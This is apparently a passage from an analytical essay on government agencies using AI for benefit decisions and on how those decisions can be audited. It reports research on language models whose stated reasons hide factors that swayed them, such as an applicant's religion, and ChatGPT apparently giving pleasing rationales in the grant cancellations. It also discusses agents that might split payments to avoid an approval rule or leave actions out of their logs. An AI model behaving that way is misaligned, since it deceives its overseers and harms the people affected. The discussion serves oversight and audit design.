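Approving policies saves work only while each policy covers many cases. Suppose that lawyers, testers and the director need 80 hours between them to approve one change to a rule. Since reviewing a decision takes ten minutes, the change must govern at least 480 decisions before approving it becomes less work than reviewing them all. The benefits agency might have 500 rules and ten million decisions:

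| How often the rules change | Changes a year | Decisions per change | Hours to approve them | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule twice a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 49 |
| Each rule every month | 6,000 | 1,667 | 480,000 | 291 |
| Every month, with separate versions for four groups of claimants | 24,000 | 417 | 1.92 million | 1,164 |

In the last row, the agency needs more people to approve its policies than the 1,010 it would need to review every decision. The rules can also conflict. 500 rules form 124,750 possible pairs and 2,000 rules form almost two million, so the work of checking for conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Software can find some conflicts, but a person has to decide which rule takes precedence.

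Until now, the effort of drafting has limited the number of changes. AI removes much of that effort, and the United Arab Emirates plans to take advantage. In January 2026 its government presented a white paper on lawmaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, the government would combine all legislation, regulation and case law in a machine-readable "digital twin". AI would help draft new laws within limits that people set, and officials would measure each law's effects as they occurred, then issue guidance or make "local adjustments".

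The white paper prioritises coherence and clarity over faster lawmaking. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, reads it as keeping an authorised person in command at every critical point. She also expects the rules for businesses to change more often. Both could be true, but the authorised people would then have more to approve. If officials adjust a rule every time the measurements change, each adjustment is a new policy, and someone has to understand it before their approval can cover the decisions made under it.

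US agencies already use AI to write regulations, according to law professor Bridget Dooling's abstract in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026). She points out that agencies do not acknowledge which rules they drafted this way and that AI-generated text can pass undetected, so someone who wants to challenge a rule in court over improper use of AI may not know which rule to challenge. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports on guidance from August about when agencies should preserve AI-related material. If an agency concludes that its prompts and early drafts are not federal records, nobody may be able to tell later how much of a rule its officials worked out themselves.

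Using AI in rulemaking could weaken the resulting rules in court. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that judges may overturn actions associated with the technology. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. So far these are warnings about what might happen.

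In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) argues that agencies with unchanged incentives may use AI to produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. He was answering a more hopeful essay by Nick Caputo, a scholar of AI governance, who agreed that agencies need incentives to use AI in the right ways. At the benefits agency, a director could receive a fluent 40-page case for every rule change, but it might not help her understand what the rule does. The test with twenty invented claimants would therefore be a better check than the quality of the document.

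### Legal limits on handing discretion to machines

Some legal systems restrict which decisions a machine may take, however well people have approved the policy. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added in 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement". An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, for example when it "may" waive a repayment. It has a margin of judgement when courts largely accept its assessment, as they do with examination marks. The section therefore allows full automation only where the policy settles the case.

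The German distinction differs from the one between structural and semantic policies. German courts treat many vague terms as having one correct application, and they can fully review whether a decision got it right. A phrase like "good cause" may therefore involve no discretion in the legal sense, even though a fixed program cannot apply it.

Social benefits in Germany come under a separate code, and section 31a of its tenth book allows a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider any relevant facts the person states that the automated procedure would miss. If a claimant writes that a cancelled flight kept her abroad, for example, the agency could not refuse her claim just by counting the days she was away. Other laws give people a right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

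In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an official had made a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest that he had asked it to waive. A tax officer typed some details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template, and the officer did not read it before it went out. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from a bank and paid. The tax office later treated the letter as a mistake and eventually waived only a very small part of the interest.

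All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its text differed from what the officer had in mind, and he warned that decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". A bid to take the case to Australia's highest court failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

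Read literally, the majority's test would find no decision in a letter that no official had any part in. That could leave the recipient worse off, because the main federal statute on judicial review provides for challenges to "decisions". *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of the word.

Inherited approval is a possible answer, since the director did reach a conclusion when she approved the rule. But her conclusion was about a class of claimants, and the majority looked for one about Pintarich's own request. The case leaves open whether a general conclusion would be enough, because an officer had been dealing with the request and both sides argued about what he had done. Parliament can settle that question by statute. Justice Kerr cited Australia's business names law, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's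 own.

### Choices made upstream

Reviewing individual decisions can miss problems that come from a system's design, which is one reason to put approval earlier. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the person at the end of the chain reviews outputs already shaped by other people's choices about what the system should optimise, which data it uses and how to measure success. Many troubling results come from systems that work as designed. He imagines a city whose software gradually moves investment towards districts that already do well and sends more police to places with more recorded crime, where they record more crime. No single decision is clearly wrong, so someone who checks them one at a time would approve them all. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to these visible results when the real authority lies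 in the design.

His remedy is for legislatures, city leaders and agencies to set limits before a system starts work, including what it may optimise, which data it may use and when it must stop for a person. Suppliers would have to show how they meet these limits before they win a contract. This supports approving policies, but it also raises the standard for approval. The director, too, acts only after others have made choices. Drafters have already chosen one version of the rule, perhaps with an AI system's help, and she may never hear about the alternatives they rejected. A risk threshold that a supplier has set inside the software may not appear in the text she signs.

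One argument for approving policies instead of individual decisions is that people can debate a rule in public. They could not debate millions of case files, which are confidential and too numerous for anyone to read. A rule may fit on a page, and journalists, charities, lawyers and opposition politicians can criticise it before it affects anyone. If one of them finds an error, correcting the rule corrects the error for every claimant.

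Robodebt shows that this can work only partly. In 2015, the cabinet proposal left income averaging out of the discussion. By the end of 2016, after the system had gone into wide use, critics were publicly questioning its accuracy and lawfulness. They were right, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Justice Murphy noted that many people on benefits are marginalised or vulnerable and poorly placed to challenge a debt, so they depend on others to notice a bad rule in time. The royal commission recommended that government consult the main advocacy groups before it carries out projects that change the social security system.

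Advocacy groups also have limited time. At 1,000 rule changes a year, they would face four every working day, and at 24,000, nearly a hundred. The agency could hold consultations only on changes that cost many people money when tested on last year's cases. But then a rule that took large sums from a few hundred people could pass with only the director's signature.

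## Whether a language model's stated reason is the rule it followed

The heating program refuses a claimant with an average income of 2,150 because it reaches the line "if income > limit: pay 0 and stop". The agency can record that line, and the record shows the actual reason for the refusal. A language model given the same file and policy might also refuse her and write "Refused under clause 1: income exceeds 2,000". That sentence would be correct, but the model generated both the refusal and the sentence from everything in its input, including her name, the tone of her letter and the order of the documents. Any of these could have affected the refusal, and the model might not mention them.

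A correct citation therefore shows that the policy can justify the decision, but not that the clause caused it. This matters little for clause 1, which requires a refusal at 2,150 whatever led the model to refuse. It matters much more for "good cause", because the model could cite clause 3 equally well to refuse a stranded traveller or to make an award. The links to clauses in Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot have the same weakness if a language model makes the assessments.

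The difference also affects later corrections. If a court rejects the agency's reading of "good cause", a search for refusals that cite that reading will miss people whom the model refused because of it while citing a different reason.

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and it is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model generates its answer partly from the text it has already written.

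### Experiments on written reasoning

In an early experiment in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples with a misleading bias, such as a pattern in the position of the answers. The models followed the bias without mentioning it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues removed a model's reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested planted hints on models trained to reason at length. These models mentioned the hint they had relied on less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

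*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to official work than planted hints, which an agency's files do not usually contain. The researchers had seven models decide loan applications, university admissions and which job applicants to interview. A separate model read a few of the files and suggested facts that might influence the decisions. For each suggested fact, the researchers produced two versions of every file, meant to differ only in that fact, and had the tested model decide both. They looked for facts that moved decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, but that the model cited in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed.

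One such fact was a loan applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

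The unmentioned effects in hiring were about three to five percentage points, mostly in favour of women and of applicants whose names suggested they were Black. If an effect of 3.7 points applied to the benefits agency's 300,000 good-cause cases, adding one irrelevant sentence to every letter would change the number of awards by about 11,100.

The evidence has limits. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. In many other combinations of model and fact, the model did cite the fact that affected its decisions. The seven models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

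Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when the file has not been altered. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions without planted hints. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model gave when it answered the same question in opposite ways under two conditions. The reasoning was usually very similar, and only the part that attributed the answer to a source changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did.

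There is also evidence that stated reasoning can be faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. *Lie to Me* cites another in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, although that study used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. So the agency might have more reason to trust the written steps on a claim with four jobs and eight changes of address than on a comparison of 2,150 with 2,000, which a model can make without writing any steps. But as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, even necessary reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer. For example, a model may need to work out a debt ratio in writing, but a fact it doesn't mention may determine how much weight it gives that ratio.

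### The same case decided twice

A language model, unlike a fixed program, may give different answers to the same facts. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled 500 hard questions from real court cases about which party should win, each with the facts and both sides' arguments. They asked leading models each question several times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes named different winners for the same question.

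*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision on whether to refuse a harmful request changed between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the rate rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one. These figures can't be applied to benefits cases. But if 1% of the 300,000 good-cause decisions made each year would come out differently on a second run, chance would determine the result for 3,000 people, and each would still receive a letter giving a reason.

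A model's decision may also depend on how a claimant writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), whose title states its general finding, includes questions about eligibility for 50 US government benefits. An agency can test for this by rewriting a claimant's letter in plainer or clumsier language without changing the facts. It can also reorder the documents in the file. If either change alters the outcome, the decision depended on something the policy does not mention.

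Stable answers do not prove that a model followed the rule it cites. A model that always favours fluent letters would give the same answer on every run and could cite clause 3 each time.

### Changing the facts to test a reason

An agency can test a stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. *Position* (2026) defines a model's reasoning as faithful if the model behaves as that reasoning implies in a new version of the case where the factors it cited as decisive are different. The agency also needs to change an irrelevant fact and check that the outcome stays the same.

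Suppose a claimant spent 19 days abroad in January 2027. She had planned to stay with her sister for 16 days, but the airline cancelled her flight home and the next free seat was three days later. The program counts the days and passes the question of good cause to a language model. The model answers: "No good cause. The claimant had planned to be away for more than two weeks in any case." To test that reason, the agency would:

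1. Run the original file 20 times, because a changed outcome means little if the model already gives different answers to the same file.
2. Identify the fact that the stated reason makes decisive. Here it is the planned length of the stay.
3. Change that fact so that the reason no longer applies, run the new version 20 times, and see whether most of the outcomes flip.
4. Return to the original, change a fact that the reason does not depend on, and see whether the outcome holds.

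| Version of the file | Planned stay | Delay | Total days abroad | Outcome that the stated reason implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 days | 3 days | 19 | No good cause |
| A: shorter plan, longer delay | 12 days | 7 days | 19 | Good cause |
| B: shorter plan, same delay | 12 days | 3 days | 15 | Good cause |
| C: she visited her brother | 16 days | 3 days | 19 | No good cause |
| D: the letter mentions her religion | 16 days | 3 days | 19 | No good cause |

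Version A keeps the total at 19 days, so it has to change both the planned stay and the delay. As a result, a model that dismisses any delay shorter than a week would also refuse the original and accept version A. Version B separates this explanation from the stated reason, because its delay is still three days. If the model accepts A but refuses B, the length of the delay probably mattered more than the reason the model gave.

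Someone must also check that each version is plausible and changes only the intended detail. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to filter out bad variations, but some odd combinations still got through. Testing all five versions takes 100 runs per claimant, or 30 million for the 300,000 good-cause cases, so the agency would probably test only some cases.

### What the test misses

A decision can stay the same after the stated reason for it is removed, even if that reason was true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact bars it from admission. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets are too high. If the family reduces them and reapplies, it is refused again because of the home. The counterfactual test would wrongly suggest that the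 assets played no part in the first decision.

The agency can reduce this problem by changing every disqualifying fact together and then restoring them one at a time. This works if the agency can list them all, but a model that judges good cause might also treat the claimant's not buying a ticket from another airline as disqualifying, and its explanation may not mention this.

The test also tends to miss small effects. If a sentence about religion shifts approvals by 3.7 percentage points, running each version of one letter 20 times would produce an average difference of less than one approval, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500 files to detect effects of this size. They could also test only the facts their model suggested after reading 30 files for each task.

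Getting every version right shows only that the model behaves as if it followed the stated rule on cases close to this one. Another rule could produce the same results. The versions above cannot show whether the model draws the line at a planned stay of 14 days or at 13 or 15. A model can also pass every version while applying a reading of "good cause" that the director would reject.

### Letting a program supply the reason

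The agency can avoid some of this testing by having a program make the decision and using the model only to read documents. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a system for benefits in which a language model extracts facts from a claimant's papers and a separate network of legal conditions determines eligibility. The network records which conditions the claimant meets, with what probability and on what assumptions. This record is part of the calculation that produced the result, so the agency doesn't have to ask the model to explain the decision.

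*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) works through a real Californian case in a similar way, with the rules and facts in a form software can check. In 2020, San Diego County proposed to stop a man's food benefit because his income exceeded the limit for a household of one, and a state hearing upheld the proposal. The method works well for rules like this income limit. If a rule depended on "good cause", the model would have to supply "yes" or "no" as one of the facts, and the trace would show how the program used that answer but not where it came from.

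Even when a program makes the decision, a language model may write the letter explaining it. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on this task, using seven rule systems that included food aid, public housing and student aid. The correct reasons were known from the rules, so the study could check whether a person who changed the facts named in an explanation would then be approved. In six of the seven systems, when several rules each barred a request, addressing only one correct reason almost never led to approval. In such cases, 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason would have left the person refused again.

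The strongest models did much better, giving explanations that a person could act on in 92% to 99% of these harder cases. Asking for every rule that applied also helped the weaker models. But a simpler remedy is for the agency's program to list every clause that bars the claim and for the letter to include the whole list. The heating program would need a small change, since it currently stops at the first such clause.

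### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars, museums and libraries. The resulting lawsuit put the prompts, spreadsheets and officials' testimony on the public record, and *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes them in detail.

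The agency's staff had already rated its grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, an official from the president's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted a short description of each into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and included a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

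Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes another instruction not to use "this initiative" or "this description". At least one answer in the court's opinion contains "This description", so either ChatGPT did not follow the instruction or Fox did not always include it.

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, on the grounds that it "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials". It also classed an edition of ancient Roman laws as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". Neither rationale explains what the project has to do with DEI. Judge McMahon thought ChatGPT might have supplied rationales to satisfy the user's perceived wishes. A researcher could test this by running the same descriptions with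 a neutral question and comparing the answers.

The letters to recipients gave different reasons. They cited the agency's changed priorities and said that each grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had made no such findings about individual recipients. DOGE staff wrote the letters and typed the signature of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

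Even the spreadsheet may not give the reason that decided whether a grant was cancelled. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it had labelled them as related to DEI. But the cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, so roughly 420 lacked that label, and only about 40 grants survived. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" after the Biden administration. A "No" from ChatGPT might therefore not have saved a grant, much as having fewer assets would not have helped the family that owned a home.

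McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the grant cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument, holding that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". Officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. The court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters, but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

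### Officials who rationalise

People also give reasons that did not produce their decisions. The Dutch head of department who saw a student arrive by car could have cited a respectable rule about parental income as the reason in the file. If agencies have always accepted such reasons from officials, demanding more from a language model may seem unfair.

A well-written reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision, whoever wrote it, so the comparison holds in one important way. American courts already allow for this by judging an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and rejecting justifications it produces later. In the grants case, the government first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered a fuller search. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but the judge instead believed what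 he had told Fox in an email of 1 April 2025, "it's your decision".

That kind of check works less well on a model. McDonald took part in the events, wrote to other people about them and could be questioned under oath. If the agency asks a model months later why it refused a claimant, the model generates a new explanation from whatever text it receives, usually with no memory of the original decision. It also has no private emails that might contradict its official reasons. Like a system designer's bad choice, any bias in the model can affect every good-cause case.

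In another respect, models are easier to check than people. An official who receives the same file 20 times, with one fact changed, will notice and remember her earlier answers. The agency can run the model afresh each time and compare the results, provided it still has the same version of the model and all the input the model had when it made the decision.

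## Authorising and recording each action

An agency that can rerun a model's decision still needs to know that the action taken afterwards matches the recorded decision. A correct award may never reach the claimant, or may go to someone else's bank account.

Suppose the agency finds in November 2027 that it wrongly refused a claimant the heating supplement for ten months. It owes her 600, and an AI agent that handles corrections prepares the payment. A structural policy requires a person to approve any payment above 500 before it goes out. The payment then passes through four steps:

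1. The AI agent sends a request to a *policy engine*, a program that compares proposed actions with the rules in force. The request names the claimant, the bank account, the amount and the version of the heating rule.
2. The policy engine can allow the payment, block it or hold it for a person. It holds this one because 600 is above the limit.
3. An official signs in to an *authorisation server*, a separate system that issues permissions, and approves the payment. The server issues a *grant* that permits one payment of 600 to this account before 18:00.
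4. The payment system, which the AI agent does not control, checks that the payment matches the grant and sends the money.

Each system writes its own entry, and all four entries carry the same request number:

| Writer | Entry for request 8841 |
|---|---|
| AI agent | Pay 600 to account ending 4417, heating rule version 1 |
| Policy engine | Held for approval under payment policy version 3 |
| Authorisation server | Grant 5120: 600 to account ending 4417, approved by official 27 at 10:02, expires 18:00 |
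| Payment system | Paid 600 to account ending 4417 at 10:04 under grant 5120 |

If the AI agent changed the account number after the approval, the payment system would refuse to pay because the number would no longer match the one in the grant. This design follows the principle of *least privilege*, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes it among ten principles for managing AI agents.

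Most payments would not need an official's approval. For a routine payment of 60, the server could issue the grant automatically under the heating rule that the director signed. Such a grant shows that the payment had permission, but not that anyone looked at the case. If 0.5% of the agency's ten million decisions led to payments above 500, officials would have 50,000 to approve. At ten minutes each, this would take about five people.

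### Clicks and grants

Many AI agents ask for approval in their own chat window instead. The official clicks "approve", and the agent records the click in its own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why this is weak evidence. The system being audited produces the record, which establishes only that somebody using the official's account clicked a button. It may not show what she was approving. If her screen showed a payment of 600 to account 4417 and the agent then sent 6,000 to another account, the log would still contain a genuine click.

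A grant that names the recipient and the amount avoids this weakness, because another system issues it and the payment system can enforce it. According to a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant. One grant can cover a batch of payments. If an official approves a list of 40 at once, neither her click nor the grant shows how carefully she read the list.

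Approval also does not guarantee that the action takes place. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents complete the actions people approve and do not carry out those they reject. Three language models worked as customer service agents for a simulated shop, where they cancelled orders, changed addresses and exchanged goods. The researchers judged each run by the shop's records rather than by the model's report of what it had done.

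The first test used 300 pairs of cases that differed only in whether the person approved or rejected the action. No model carried out a rejected action, but seven of the 300 approved ones remained unfinished. In a further 3,300 runs with approval, the models finished 3,232, or 97.9%. GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of the 68 failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for six. In a typical failure, the model cancelled one of two approved orders and then asked again about the other. Some requests for a second approval were reasonable, such as when a price difference emerged only after the first approval.

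The software around the models caused larger losses. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, dropped 336 of 672 approved actions when a workflow paused and resumed. The approvals were still recorded, but the framework no longer treated the work as pending. After the researchers repaired the code that resumes a workflow, all 672 actions were carried out. Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply.

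Other software took actions that people had not authorised. In tests of a framework called Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead. Deng and colleagues also ran public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting online services. Of the 59 that they could compare, four carried out the action after the person had chosen "Reject". Three of these never checked the answer, and the fourth followed a rejection branch that set the status to "Approved".

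Deng and colleagues chose cases that were likely to cause trouble, so these percentages do not predict how often approvals fail in ordinary use. But the faults are real, and an agency that only counted approval clicks would miss them. If an agency approved 50,000 payments and 2% never went out, about 1,000 people would be waiting for money that the approval log showed as settled. The agency would find the missing payments by comparing approvals with the payment system's entries.

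### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must provide before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They name five conditions, each of which can fail while the other four hold:

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the record of the 600 payment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent used the payment system, but not the amount or the account |
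| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows two payments of 300, but not that the policy engine had just held one of 600 |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | It shows an approval without a time, which could have come after the payment |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that paid, but not the agent or official that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

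Lifecycle coverage, which includes recording blocked attempts, is easy to overlook. If an agent makes two payments of 300, each complies with the policy on payments above 500. Only the record of an earlier, blocked attempt to pay the full sum shows that the agent may have split it to avoid the policy. The researchers also distinguish between recording an action and recording enough about it. A log that includes every payment but omits the amounts can be nearly useless.

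Nian and colleagues use this framework to derive a short result about missing fields. If a field needed to check a policy is absent from every entry that could bear on that policy, the verdict is *undecidable*, meaning the record cannot show either compliance or a violation. They admit that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from the definitions, but its practical consequences are large.

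Suppose payments above 500 must be approved before the money is sent. If the designers left the time of approval out of the record, an approval at 10:02, before the money was sent, and one at 10:30, after it was sent, would produce identical entries. Recording more payments in the same format would not help, because the new entries would also lack the time. Payments of 60 could still be checked, since the amount shows that they needed no approval, but no one could tell from the records whether any of the 50,000 payments above 500 followed the rule.

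Later analysis cannot restore a field the agency did not record, so the agency has to list the fields each policy requires before applying that policy. A change to the policy may require a change to the log. Deciding which fields would be enough is much harder for a semantic policy such as "good cause". Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural policies and leave the rest as an open problem.

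They support their argument with measurements from three tools that members of the group built. Aegis checks an agent's actions before they take effect and writes a protected record of each. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. At the median, checking one action for each of the agency's ten million decisions would add about 23 hours of computing time a year.

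False alarms would be a bigger burden for the agency. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers prepared, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the agency would get 120,000 false alarms a year. If each took ten minutes to review, they would occupy 12 full-time reviewers.

Another of the tools scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 134 of them with high confidence. These findings are indirect evidence because they concern security, not audit records, and some may be mistaken. When the group scanned a different platform with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false alarms.

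The third tool is designed to identify which agent was responsible after the logs have disappeared. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. With all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only about 22% to 24% of the time. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, and nobody outside their group has repeated these tests.

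### How a log shows tampering

A log is *tamper-evident* if an outsider can detect changes to it. The usual method starts with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one digit gives a very different one. For modern hashes such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

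In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant 5120: 600 to account 4417 | none | a91c |
| 2 | Paid 600 under grant 5120 | a91c | 07fe |
| 3 | Grant 5121: 840 to account 2290 | 07fe | d35b |

Each entry's fingerprint is computed from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If an employee changes 600 to 900 in entry 1, its fingerprint is no longer a91c, but entry 2 still contains a91c. If she corrects entry 2, its fingerprint also changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the change, she has to rewrite every later entry in the log.

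A computer can do that quickly, so a chain alone does not stop somebody who controls the whole log. The agency can add a *digital signature* to each entry, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with a matching public key. An employee without the secret key can rewrite the chain but cannot sign it. To guard against the person inside the agency who holds the key, the agency can send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outside body, such as the national audit office. A rewritten log would then have a different fingerprint from the one the audit office holds.

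The protection covers a log only from the time the agency applies it. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log does not show whether anyone changed it before then.

None of these methods can detect an event that nobody recorded. If the AI agent pays 840 to a stranger and doesn't record it, the next entry still links correctly to the last one, and every signature is valid. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unrecorded payment never gets a number. These methods also don't stop an agent from recording something false. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

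So the agency has to compare the AI agent's log with one the agent does not write, such as the payment system's, and look for entries missing from either. If a payment appears only in the payment system's log, the agent probably failed to record it. An entry that appears only in the agent's log is either false or describes a payment that never went out.

Refusals are harder to check this way because there is no payment for the bank to record. Claims that an AI agent loses are even harder to check. The agency could have its online portal issue a numbered receipt before the agent receives the claim, and have a separate system send the decision letters. Any receipt without a matching letter would then indicate an unanswered claim.

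### Three verdicts on one claim

Zhao uses an invented case to show how an auditor would use such records. A firm has an AI agent that summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it does not define the period it covers or what counts as approval.

Zhao therefore rewrites the statement to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must comply with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must first approve a grant that names the recipient and contains the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor will use the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

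Before looking at any of these records, the auditor and the firm agree on how to reach a verdict. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every email and that every email complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Four emails show how this works:

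| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | Complied |
| tx-23 | The agent's log has a click on "confirm" but no grant, and the server's complete log has no grant either | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | Undecidable |
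| Unnumbered | The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. A person may well have meant to approve it, but P-7 requires a grant. The auditor would be wrong to report a violation for tx-31, because the missing log may have contained a valid grant. The firm's failure to keep that log is a separate fault. Somebody else may have sent the unnumbered email from the agent's account, so the auditor needs another record to identify the sender.

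Even without tx-23, the claim would not be supported, because two emails remain unresolved. Supporting a claim about thousands of actions requires evidence about every one of them, although a single violation can contradict it. Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never provide this evidence. For example, two different histories of March could produce the same log. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In the other, it also sent a third without a grant and did not record it. An auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be false in the second. Signatures do not help, because the signed entries are also identical.

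A benefits agency's claim that "every decision follows approved policy" is as vague as the firm's statement. The agency could check a narrower claim, such as that every payment above 500 in November 2027 had a grant under version 3 of the payment policy. It would need many such claims to cover its work, and most of them would not cover decisions about good cause.

### Recording every order in the stock market

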